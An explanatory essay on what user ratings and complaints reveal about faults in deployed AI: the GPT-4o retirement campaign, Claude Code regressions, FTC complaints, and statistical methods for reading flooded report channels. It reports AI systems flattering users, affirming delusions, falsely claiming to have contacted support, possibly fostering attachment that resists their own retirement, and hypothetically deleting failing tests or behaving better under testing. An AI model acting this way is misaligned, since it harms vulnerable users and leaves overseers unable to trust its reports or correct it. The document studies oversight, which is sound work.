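Training on approval does not necessarily reproduce this pattern in full. The researchers generated 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the best of up to 32 responses to each prompt. Disempowering replies were about as common among its choices as they were without this selection. The broader training goals may have removed most of the incentive to give such replies, but they did not discourage them.

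### Did GPT-4o help write its own defence?

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users demanded the old model back. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (Willison, 2025). In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Users campaigning to keep the model had flooded the chat during one of Altman's interviews, written open letters and signed petitions, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*.

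The number of posts is a poor measure of how many people took part. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories.

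Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Three months before Wu's paper, the #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) cited an analysis of exactly that many posts, so the study may not be independent of the #Keep4o campaign. Wu also classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute.

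OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o and related models. The petition *Save GPT-4o* disputes this figure, arguing that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to other models. The head of ChatGPT had confirmed that it could do so when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. Even if the figure is right, 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users is about 800,000 people, far more than the few hundred accounts in Lai's sample.

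GPT-4o may have written some of the appeals. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said he had received quite a few private messages asking for its return, many "clearly written by 4o". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces his post and a reply from another user, who thought it was scarier that 4o had not written them. Roon's claim is one person's impression, and he was not neutral. Wu quotes a later post in which he called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

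*The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes a wider pattern, based on a manual review of hundreds of Reddit accounts. People were posting manifestos, poems and appeals for AI rights that their chatbots had mostly written. Most of these cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, which the essay credits with having "inspired a successful campaign" for the model's return in August. But the review was a search for unusual accounts, so it can't show how much of the campaign the model wrote, or whether users would have protested anyway.

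Someone who asks GPT-4o to write a plea may be sincere, but the model may also have helped create the feeling behind it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. In August 2025, Altman raised a related concern about people who believe they feel better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudges them away from their longer-term wellbeing.

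A developer might want to know whether a model is good for the people most attached to it. If 5% of them would campaign for a model that had helped them, and 5% would also campaign for one that had only made them dependent, the campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way. This would be true even if every plea were sincere and written by hand.

The pleas were still good evidence that a sudden removal would upset people and disrupt their work. Altman admitted it had been a mistake to remove models people depended on in their workflows without warning. Some of the campaign's later complaints were also easy to check. Its February 2026 press release accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of plenty of notice, and the company had given about two weeks. Readers can judge whether that was enough without knowing whether GPT-4o was good for its users.

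The campaign also influenced later models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says it considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets people adjust the chatbot's warmth. These changes may simply give people a style they enjoy. But if training GPT-4o on users' approval helped create their attachment to it, the model indirectly shaped the feedback that OpenAI used to design its successors.

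### Protecting ratings, and relying on them less

People can also manipulate ratings deliberately, as some sellers do with product reviews. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single ordinary user's ratings can cause lasting changes in a model that trains on them. Organised voting can sway public rankings of AI models.

Hillel and colleagues recommend auditing user feedback and being more cautious about training on it unfiltered. A developer could also limit how much each account's ratings count, if it kept user IDs long enough to apply the limit. But this would not correct for a preference for flattery that millions of honest users share.

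Screening the model's replies during training does not fully solve the problem either. Williams and colleagues tried using another language model as the judge, and also tried further safety training. Both methods helped in some simulations but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking the release, even when A/B tests look good. This policy would have given the expert testers' doubts more weight. It may delay good updates, since a few testers can be wrong, and OpenAI did not say how serious a doubt must be to block a release. The company also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a vote, but they may be unusually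 enthusiastic users.

Developers can also use ratings to choose which conversations to read, rather than to reward the model. Nam and colleagues suggest a similar use for the emotional tone of messages, as a way to find revealing conversations. A forged rating then wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time but does not directly train the model. Developers still need to read some conversations rated thumbs-up, because reading only the complaints would miss users who liked misleading answers.

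Sharma and colleagues suggest training on longer-term outcomes and having the assistant check in with users periodically. A user who liked a chatbot's draft of a message to an estranged relative might later regret sending it. Check-ins would reveal some of this regret, but they would work less well for false beliefs. Most users who had acted on beliefs that Claude helped distort still held them, so they would probably have given it another thumbs-up.

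## Which faults in deployed AI have user reports revealed?

Users exposed the flattery in a ChatGPT update within days by posting examples. Many Claude Code users are programmers who can describe a fault precisely, and they were right that the tool had got worse in spring 2026. Even so, Anthropic needed weeks to find out why, and some of the users' explanations were wrong or remain unproven.

### Three changes to Claude Code

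The faults lay in the program around the model, not in the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
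| A limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change because users had complained in February that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, a medium level of reasoning was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so Anthropic made it the default and announced this in a pop-up. Other users then complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that people could change the setting, but most kept the default, which a developer could easily mistake for satisfaction. Whichever setting a developer chooses, most of the feedback will come from users who dislike it.

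The bug came from an attempt to save computation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, which gives the model a record of why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted reasoning again at every later turn, so the model continued with less and less of that record. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this led to a seemingly unrelated complaint, that some users were reaching their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

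The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no problem. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only during the investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Few users could have detected such a small drop on their own, since even a five-point drop takes more than 1,000 tasks on each version to detect reliably.

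The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the tool. Many employees were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic also regarded sessions left idle for over an hour as a corner case, although the independent developer Simon Willison uses them routinely. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

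Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. Sorting them by whether the session had been idle might have revealed the bug quickly, but users had no reason to mention taking a break. A full record of the session could show the break even if the user didn't know it mattered. This may be why Anthropic credited people who had used its feedback command, which sends the conversation, and people who had posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

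### A complaint that Claude wrote

The best-known complaint appeared on GitHub on 2 April and drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that the GitHub account belonged to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who had linked to it from LinkedIn. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted a copy of the complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), and said that Claude had produced it from his data.

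One complaint about a $400-a-month subscription was machine-written but had a real grievance behind it. Claude analysed 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing almost 235,000 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command). Few customers would do that much work by hand to complain about a subscription.

For one user, Claude read an average of 6.6 files per edit until 12 February and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and the user interrupted it about six times as often. Many other users described similar symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms align closely with the causes Anthropic found, although Anthropic did not verify every claim.

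The dates fit much less well. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic's first change. The bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the limit on replies came two weeks after the complaint. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, the user who filed it said he had been running Claude at maximum effort. If so, the lower default should not have affected him. Anthropic's account confirms that Claude Code got worse for many people, but it may not explain what happened in these sessions.

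The work had also changed. In early March the user went from running one to three sessions at once to more than five or ten, across ten projects. Judging from the published figures, Claude's edits rose from about 80 a day in the "good" period to about 930 a day in the "degraded" one. Claude may have read less before each edit because the tasks were different or, as one critic in the discussion suggested, because so many agents had left the code in a mess. The extra sessions could not explain a decline in February if they began only in March. But Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February, and the analysis does not separate it from the previous model.

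Some of the complaint's statistics are much weaker than they look. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first three days of the logs, 30 January to 1 February, to 6.3 the following week. That percentage fall is as large as the one in the complaint's headline comparison, and it happened within the "good" period. The complaint also reports that a script caught Claude stopping early or disowning errors 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to this behaviour, adding each phrase after an incident, so it could hardly have caught anything earlier.

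Claude also tested a popular theory that the tool reasoned less during American working hours. Its March estimates suggested the opposite, with 18% less reasoning outside those hours. Claude still treated the hourly variation as evidence that Anthropic was rationing reasoning, although one of the hours had only 13 samples.

A user can generate dozens of precise statistics with a language model with almost no effort, but readers still have to work out which ones are meaningful. The report ends with a note written by Claude, which includes a statement that it cannot tell from the inside how deeply it is thinking and a plea to Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think". The plea adds no evidence, but it probably helped the complaint spread.

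### The dispute over hidden reasoning

The complaint's central allegation was that Anthropic had cut Claude's reasoning and then hidden it from users. The reasoning text did disappear from the logs between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that this change affected only the display. He wrote that the model was still reasoning and that Claude had probably misinterpreted the text's absence from the logs.

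That reply answers only part of the allegation. Claude had estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 cases where both were available, the signature's length had closely tracked the length of the reasoning. By this estimate, reasoning had fallen by 67% in late February, when all of it was still visible, so the later change to the display cannot explain the drop. Cherny pointed to a better candidate explanation, "adaptive thinking", which Anthropic had introduced on 9 February and which lets the model decide how much to reason about each request.

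The complaint is less convincing when it links the decline to the hiding of the reasoning, because by its own measures the decline began weeks earlier. Anthropic had lowered the default level of reasoning just before it began hiding the text, so users got worse results as they lost a way to see why. Their suspicion was understandable, but they could not tell from the timing which change was responsible.

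Cherny asked dissatisfied users for the identification numbers of their feedback reports, so that his team could check whether the results came from a bug or were "within variance". One user supplied five. After reading the conversations, Cherny confirmed that every request had used high effort. But Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a software version, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned at length.

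Those five conversations gave Anthropic a more specific lead than the long statistical report did, but they did not establish the cause. Cherny suggested switching off adaptive thinking, but the same user soon reported more bad results with it off. Anthropic's later account does not list adaptive thinking among the three causes.

Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, the day after Cherny's first reply. It says it did so because of feedback from more customers, and does not mention Laurenzo's complaint. The complaint may have added to the pressure, but there is no evidence that it led Anthropic to find any of the three faults.

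Fortune reports that some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Others objected that the company had closed the GitHub issue while Cherny was still investigating reports elsewhere.

### The three bugs of August 2025

In early August 2025, Claude users began to report worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three infrastructure bugs.

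The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, the second corrupted the model's output, and the third came from a flaw in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which left Anthropic with a "confusing mix of reports" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

Learn Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the routing bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A change on 29 August made the problem much worse, and the bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic found that about 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected less than 0.0004% of requests. Two programmers could therefore give accurate but conflicting reports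 about whether Claude had become unreliable.

Even a rate of 0.8% could mean serious trouble for a few people, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages in one conversation. If 0.8% of messages go wrong at random, just over half the people get at least one bad reply, and most of them get only one or two. If whole conversations go wrong instead, eight people find the tool unusable and the other 992 notice nothing. The developer sees the same average error rate in both cases, but those eight people have much more reason to complain.

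Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a company explanation quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). The company also said its privacy rules hampered the investigation. Users who submitted their conversations gave engineers evidence the engineers could not freely look up themselves.

The rise in the number of reports prompted the investigation. If machine-written complaints had made the normal volume larger and more erratic, Anthropic might have taken longer to notice the rise.

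### Can thousands of users be wrong?

In both episodes, many users suspected that Anthropic was weakening Claude on purpose. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that the company lacked the computing capacity to serve its growing number of customers. As in 2025, Anthropic denied reducing quality to cope with demand. Users were partly right about the motive, since the lower default and the attempt to delete old reasoning were meant to save time or computation. But no public evidence shows that Anthropic secretly weakened the model when its servers were busy.

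These episodes may make users seem more reliable than they are, because a company that investigates complaints and finds no bug usually doesn't publish the result. Unfounded mass complaints about a model are not necessarily rare, even though none seems to have been documented in as much detail as these episodes.

Thousands of sincere users could easily report that a model has declined when it hasn't changed. Suppose a new model completes 90% of tasks, and 100,000 people each try it on ten. About 35,000 of them will see it succeed every time. Most of those people will later run into failures, so the model will seem worse to them. People who were unlucky at the start will think it has improved, but they have no reason to complain.

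One commenter in the Hacker News discussion found that his messages to Claude had contained about twice as many expletives in the past week as in the three weeks before. "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," he wrote. Other commenters had noticed no decline, and several of them said they gave Claude small, well-defined tasks. Another pointed to a public tracker of Claude Code's performance, which showed no problem.

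The tracker was falsely reassuring, because the lower default and the bug were both in effect that day. If it ran each test in a new session, as benchmarks usually do, it could not have triggered a bug that appeared only after an hour's break. Complaints that a model has got worse are therefore hard to refute as well as to confirm. How strongly a wave of complaints suggests a real fault depends on how often similar waves occur when nothing is wrong, and only the developers have the records to estimate that.

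### What people told the FTC about chatbots

The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year, according to Gizmodo, which obtained them through a public records request for *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Many were about mundane problems, such as difficulty cancelling a subscription. One user reported that their dog fell ill after ChatGPT gave bad advice on feeding it, and another reported that they burned their skin following its instructions for cleaning a washing machine.

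The most alarming complaints concern mental health. In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was telling him to stop taking his medication and warning him that his parents were dangerous. She could not find a phone number for OpenAI. A user in Virginia reported going without sleep for more than 24 hours after ChatGPT described assassination plots against them and, when asked, said the plots were real.

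The Utah complaint and one from Washington state, about a conversation on 11 April, describe ChatGPT affirming users' delusions before the flattering update of 24 April. If the complaints are accurate, the problem existed before that update, and withdrawing the update would not have ended it.

Neither Gizmodo nor the public can check the complaints, because the FTC removed the names. The FTC receives mainly a description, while OpenAI may hold the conversation. Distressed users can also delete evidence. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints about several AI companies. In one, a parent who had discussed their son's funeral with ChatGPT was so disturbed by a remark about sexually assaulting a child that they deleted every conversation and kept only screenshots. Another complainant, in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), alleged that ChatGPT had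 produced pictures of them being killed and a false promissory note. Saved files would make that allegation easier to check.

A chatbot probably helped to write some of these complaints. The one from Washington state is a numbered, timed account of 71 exchanges over 57 minutes, written in legal language and presented as "admissible testimony from within the system itself". If ChatGPT wrote it, the user was relying on ChatGPT to confirm that it had wrongly confirmed their beliefs. The complaint could still be true, and OpenAI could check its details against the stored conversation.

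Other people cited the chatbot's statements about itself, including one who told the FTC that ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous and programmed to deceive. Such admissions are poor evidence of how OpenAI built the system, because leading questions can produce them. A Pennsylvania user had a stronger case, because ChatGPT had repeatedly claimed to have alerted human support staff and saved the user's writing when it had done neither. A transcript could confirm these false claims without anyone having to decide why the model made them.

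The FTC puts complaints into a database that other law enforcement agencies can use. It does not reply to each one, but uses them to warn consumers about trends and decide what to investigate. When FedScoop asked whether the agency was using them to investigate any AI company, a spokesperson did not say. Complaint counts could also be misleading, since some complaints filed against Elon Musk's xAI were about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with it.

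### What users cannot report

A person in the middle of a delusion may see nothing to report. The mother in Utah complained on her son's behalf, and a user in Florida complained only after realising that a seemingly spiritual relationship with ChatGPT was artificial. Someone who lives alone and never recognises the delusion will not appear in the FTC's files.

People also don't complain about what they enjoy. Several users complained to the FTC because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, and one described shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat. The same database contains complaints from people who say a chatbot's apparent warmth harmed them and from people who want that warmth back. Both groups may be describing real distress, but an overseer who counted them together as "mental health complaints" would miss the difference between them.

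Companies run coding agents in automated pipelines, where one program passes work to the next, sometimes with nobody watching. A user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but can go unnoticed in a pipeline until several tasks later. By then, the person who finds the damage may not know which step caused it. As agents do more work unsupervised, people will see fewer of their faults as they happen.

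People who use an AI system to harm others have no reason to complain when it helps them. A fraudster will not report a chatbot for writing a persuasive scam, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Outsiders cannot see private conversations, so they can complain only about what an AI system says in public, as someone did to the FTC about antisemitic claims by xAI's chatbot, Grok.

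Some misconduct appears only in tests or logs. A programmer sees the finished code but may not see whether the agent read the relevant files before changing the code. The deception that California's SB 53 treats as a critical safety incident is aimed at the model's developer, so an ordinary user would have little chance of discovering it.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test in 1% of tasks instead of fixing the error that caused the failure. If users notice one case in ten and report 1% of the cases they notice, the developer will receive one report for every 100,000 tasks. A tester who ran 1,000 tasks and read the logs would expect to find ten cases. But if the agent behaved better when it was being tested, the developer would have to look for deleted tests in its records of real use.

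## How can information be recovered from a flooded channel?

An overseer can recover some of the lost information without making it harder to complain. Drug regulators have long faced a similar problem. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but nobody knows what share of cases gets reported, and publicity can change that share.

### Comparing shares instead of totals

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a measure that doesn't depend on the total. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular condition, divided by the same share for other drugs:

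PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

For a chatbot, *a* could be the number of complaints that a new model gave wrong drug doses, and *b* the number of all other complaints about that model. *c* and *d* are the same two counts for the developer's other models. If 60 of 1,000 complaints about the new model concern wrong doses, compared with 40 of 4,000 about the others, the shares are 6% and 1%, so the PRR is 6.

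| What changes | Dose complaints, new model | Dose complaints, other models | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 1,000 | 40 of 4,000 | 6 |
| Ten times as many complaints of every kind | 600 of 10,000 | 400 of 40,000 | 6 |
| 5,000 unrelated complaints about the new model | 60 of 6,000 | 40 of 4,000 | 1 |
| 200 fabricated dose complaints about the other models | 60 of 1,000 | 240 of 4,200 | 1.05 |
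| 200 fabricated dose complaints about the new model | 260 of 1,200 | 40 of 4,000 | 22 |

Growth in complaints does not change the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) if every subject grows by the same factor, even if only complaints about the new model increase, and even if they increase tenfold. Targeted growth can hide a real fault or make one appear where none exists, and 200 well-targeted complaints can hide a real fault as effectively as 5,000 unrelated ones.

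Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2, and chi-squared was at least 4, suggesting that the difference was not just chance. For 15 new drugs, this produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further investigation. AI developers should likewise expect some complaints to reflect who uses a product rather than what the product does. A companion chatbot may get many complaints that mention loneliness because lonely people choose it.

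A high proportional reporting ratio (PRR) shows only that people report something unusually often, not how risky it is. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, and add that experts still have to review the individual reports. The PRR also misses faults that all models share equally, because these faults raise both of the shares it compares.

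Targeted growth has already distorted drug safety data. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined American reports linking drugs to the death of bone tissue, using the reporting odds ratio, a measure similar to the PRR. For tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug involved in mass litigation, the ratio was 157.9, and lawyers had filed 84.5% of the cases. The ratio was 6.33 among reports from health professionals. Ratios from Canada (6.24) and Japan (10.5) were also far lower, although they were based on only 3 and 18 cases.

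Heavy reporting of some drugs also made others look safer, and the fabricated complaints about other models have the same effect in the table. Removing the drugs that dominated the reports raised the ratios for the rest about 2.35-fold. Deleting the lawyers' reports would not have removed all the distortion, because people recruited by law firms can also file as ordinary consumers. Comparing several channels was more useful, and an AI developer could compare complaints from its public form with reports from hospitals that use its model, for example.

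An overseer who knows the makeup of a system's users can instead compare it with the makeup of the complainants. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group's share of reports exceeds its share of the population. The paper applies its tests retrospectively to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The tests identified men aged 18 to 29 as overrepresented after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the settings. Knowing in advance which condition to look for made the task easier.

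The method requires a limit on how much any group over-reports. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25%, a group that sends 1.75 times its expected share of reports has at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk. A campaign by one group of users would break that limit.

### Reports drafted by the same AI

Tenfold growth in reports leaves the PRR at 6 but raises chi-squared from about 102 to about 1,020, so the same result looks far more certain. The extra certainty is justified only if the new reports are independent. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that their coding agent has become worse, and the chatbot suggests the same wrong cause to many of them. Those people's reports will agree on the cause only because the chatbot suggested it.

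A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of reports and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 reports carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Another 9,000 would add almost nothing, because the equivalent number of independent reports cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 20.

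The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, and there seem to be no measurements for AI-drafted complaints. Researchers have measured much higher correlations among AI models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label the logical relationship between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong label. Complaints should be less alike than these judgements, because each user starts from their own experience.

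Researchers disagree about how similar AI-written texts are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, and that different prompts make the answers more varied. But they still found some remaining similarity and do not settle whether the larger claim is true.

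AI can also change how upset a user sounds. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that language models roughly double the use of both positive and negative emotional language. An overseer who ranks complaints by how angry they sound may therefore be ranking them partly by whether the user wrote with AI.

The formula should apply only to what the AI contributed. If a thousand people complain with the same chatbot's help and each attaches a different conversation, the overseer has a thousand conversations to check, though their shared explanation of the cause may provide little more evidence than one opinion. A real fault also makes reports agree, so agreement alone is not a reason for suspicion.

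### Using duplicates to estimate what is missing

Developers often close duplicate reports without further analysis, but duplicates can show how quickly people report a fault. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicates to study reports of fallen trees, open fire hydrants and similar problems in New York and Chicago. Once a first report showed that a problem existed, they counted further reports until an inspection or another cut-off, then divided that count by the elapsed time to get the reporting rate.

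Suppose a developer follows ten faults for 30 days each after the first report and receives 60 more reports about them, or 0.2 a day for each fault. If people report at a steady rate, a new fault will wait an average of five days for its first report. At that rate, if faults last ten days before an update happens to remove them, about 14% (*e*^−2) will never be reported.

Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers took about 2.2 days on average to report a dangerous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days to report one in similar condition in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others. The researchers checked the method using storms, because they knew roughly when those trees had fallen.

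The method works only if people report independently and the receiver records duplicates. It works best for problems that many strangers can see, and is harder to apply to private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. Most chatbot conversations are private too, but many users can independently run into the same fault in a model. Reports would no longer be independent if a viral post sent thousands of people to look for a fault they had not noticed.

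Machine-written duplicates would make reporting look more complete than it is. If agents sent another 540 reports about the ten faults, the rate would appear to be two a day, and the developer would conclude that almost no fault goes unreported. Liu and colleagues removed repeat reports from the same caller, and an AI developer could do the same if it kept user IDs. No correction can help with faults that users never notice, since these produce no reports.

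### Random samples of reports and users

An overseer who can't check every report can check a random sample. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen reports prove true, then probably between 11% and 21% of all the reports are true. In a channel with 10,000 reports, that means roughly 1,100 to 2,100 true ones. Checking 200 would give about as precise a percentage for 100,000 reports, so the overseer doesn't have to check more reports as more come in.

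The sample has to be random, because the most detailed reports may not be typical of the rest. It may also be better to sample accounts rather than messages, because if one account sent 9,000 of the 10,000 reports, about 180 of 200 randomly chosen messages would come from it.

Random checks are a good way to estimate how common a problem is, but they can easily miss rare ones. If only 20 of the 10,000 reports describe a dangerous fault, a sample of 200 has a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. Overseers therefore also need a way to pick out reports that look serious.

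A random survey of users reaches people who never complain, and nobody can flood it by sending more messages, because the developer chooses whom to ask. The survey of people living near US airports found widespread annoyance. The complaint count could not measure this because one household filed so many of the complaints.

Surveys have trouble with rare faults, however. If wrong doses affected 2,000 of a million users, 5,000 survey responses would include about ten of them. If 1% of the other respondents mistakenly said they had received a wrong dose, the false reports would outnumber the real cases five to one. The developer could ask everyone who reports a wrong dose for permission to check their conversations. It would also have to allow for people who ignore the survey, since affected users may be more willing to answer.

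### Asking follow-up questions

Follow-up questions can get information that the first message left out. In the gym app experiment by Ebrahimi Pourasad and colleagues, 54% of the feature requests made with the AI tool explained the underlying problem, while none of those made with the plain form did. On a scale from 0 to 2, bug reports from the tool scored 2 for explaining how to reproduce the bug, compared with 0.14 for the form. Much of the improvement in bug reports came from the app's automatic log of the user's actions, not from the questions.

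The tool's first guesses at what people wanted to report were right only about 30% of the time. The test had seven participants, all with a researcher beside them, so it cannot show how many people would give up partway in normal use. Asking questions immediately is still probably better than asking later, because earlier research the team cites found that many users never reply to follow-ups sent later.

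Public bodies have begun to ask people who use AI for a plainer account of their problem. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI use doesn't matter if they can understand the problem. If they can't, it advises them to phone or write to the person and ask for an explanation in the person's own words. The office has also added this request to the top of its complaint form. The guidance gives no figures on whether this works. An AI can also imitate a personal account, and the guidance suggests a prompt for getting a simple complaint written "in my own voice".

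An overseer can reduce repetition by showing people what others have already reported. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* explains that mySociety's website for reporting street problems does this, so one person's report can save others from having to make the same one. But fewer duplicates mean less data for the method Liu and colleagues use. Someone who has read the existing reports may also copy their explanation of the fault, and a fabricator can use those reports as a model for fake ones.

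### Letting AI sort the reports

AI can read every report, which no human team could do on a large channel. If 20 of 10,000 reports are serious, and an AI finds 18 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, staff have about 118 reports to read instead of 10,000. Only about 15% of those will be serious, but one person can read them all in a day.

The same error rate causes much more trouble when an AI checks a product's ordinary output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, a 2026 study of 21 AI checks on an educational product, warns that once real failures become rare, false alarms can far outnumber them at a false-positive rate of 1%. It recommends testing such checks on severe cases they must always catch, so that developers do not reduce false alarms by making the checks too lenient.

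Wrong dismissals are more dangerous than false alarms, because nobody sees the report again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examines AI agents that decide whether to dismiss security alerts or pass them to an analyst. The agents dismissed 602 real attacks, 211 of them without retrieving any records. They also correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts without retrieving records, so the shortcut would have looked efficient to anyone who did not check the mistakes.

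Asking the AI to reconsider did not reliably help. One self-review method raised false alarms from 8 to 65. With another, the agent correctly passed on 67 attacks instead of 121. A developer could instead stop its AI from closing any complaint until it has retrieved the stored conversation, although the AI could still misinterpret it.

Sorting rules can also discard genuine reports. *TianoForge* (2026) describes a system that looks for invalid and duplicate bug reports about firmware, the software that starts a computer. The system treats a report as invalid if it lacks enough information to investigate, but keeps it when in doubt. If a frightened user writes only "it told my son to stop his tablets", the report might fail that test, although a developer could find the conversation through the user's account. Merging reports is also risky, because an AI might combine complaints about children's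 doses with complaints about adults' doses, and the developer may then fix one fault and close both sets of complaints.

Researchers who sort software reports often combine AI with human checks. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes a process where an AI makes the first selection and people concentrate on the most uncertain cases. It gives an average false-positive rate of 11.19%. For a safety channel, the number of genuine reports the AI rejected would matter more, but the false-positive rate doesn't measure that.

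Staff can estimate how many genuine reports an AI has rejected by checking a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose the AI rejects 9,000 reports, and staff find no genuine ones in a random sample of 300. The developer can then be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the rejected reports are genuine, though that could still be 90 people with a real problem.

### When a developer's AI judges complaints about itself

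A developer will often find it cheapest to sort complaints with its own model, which may be the model the complaints are about. If that model gave a wrong dose because it had learned the wrong figure, it may mark its answer as correct and reject the complaint.

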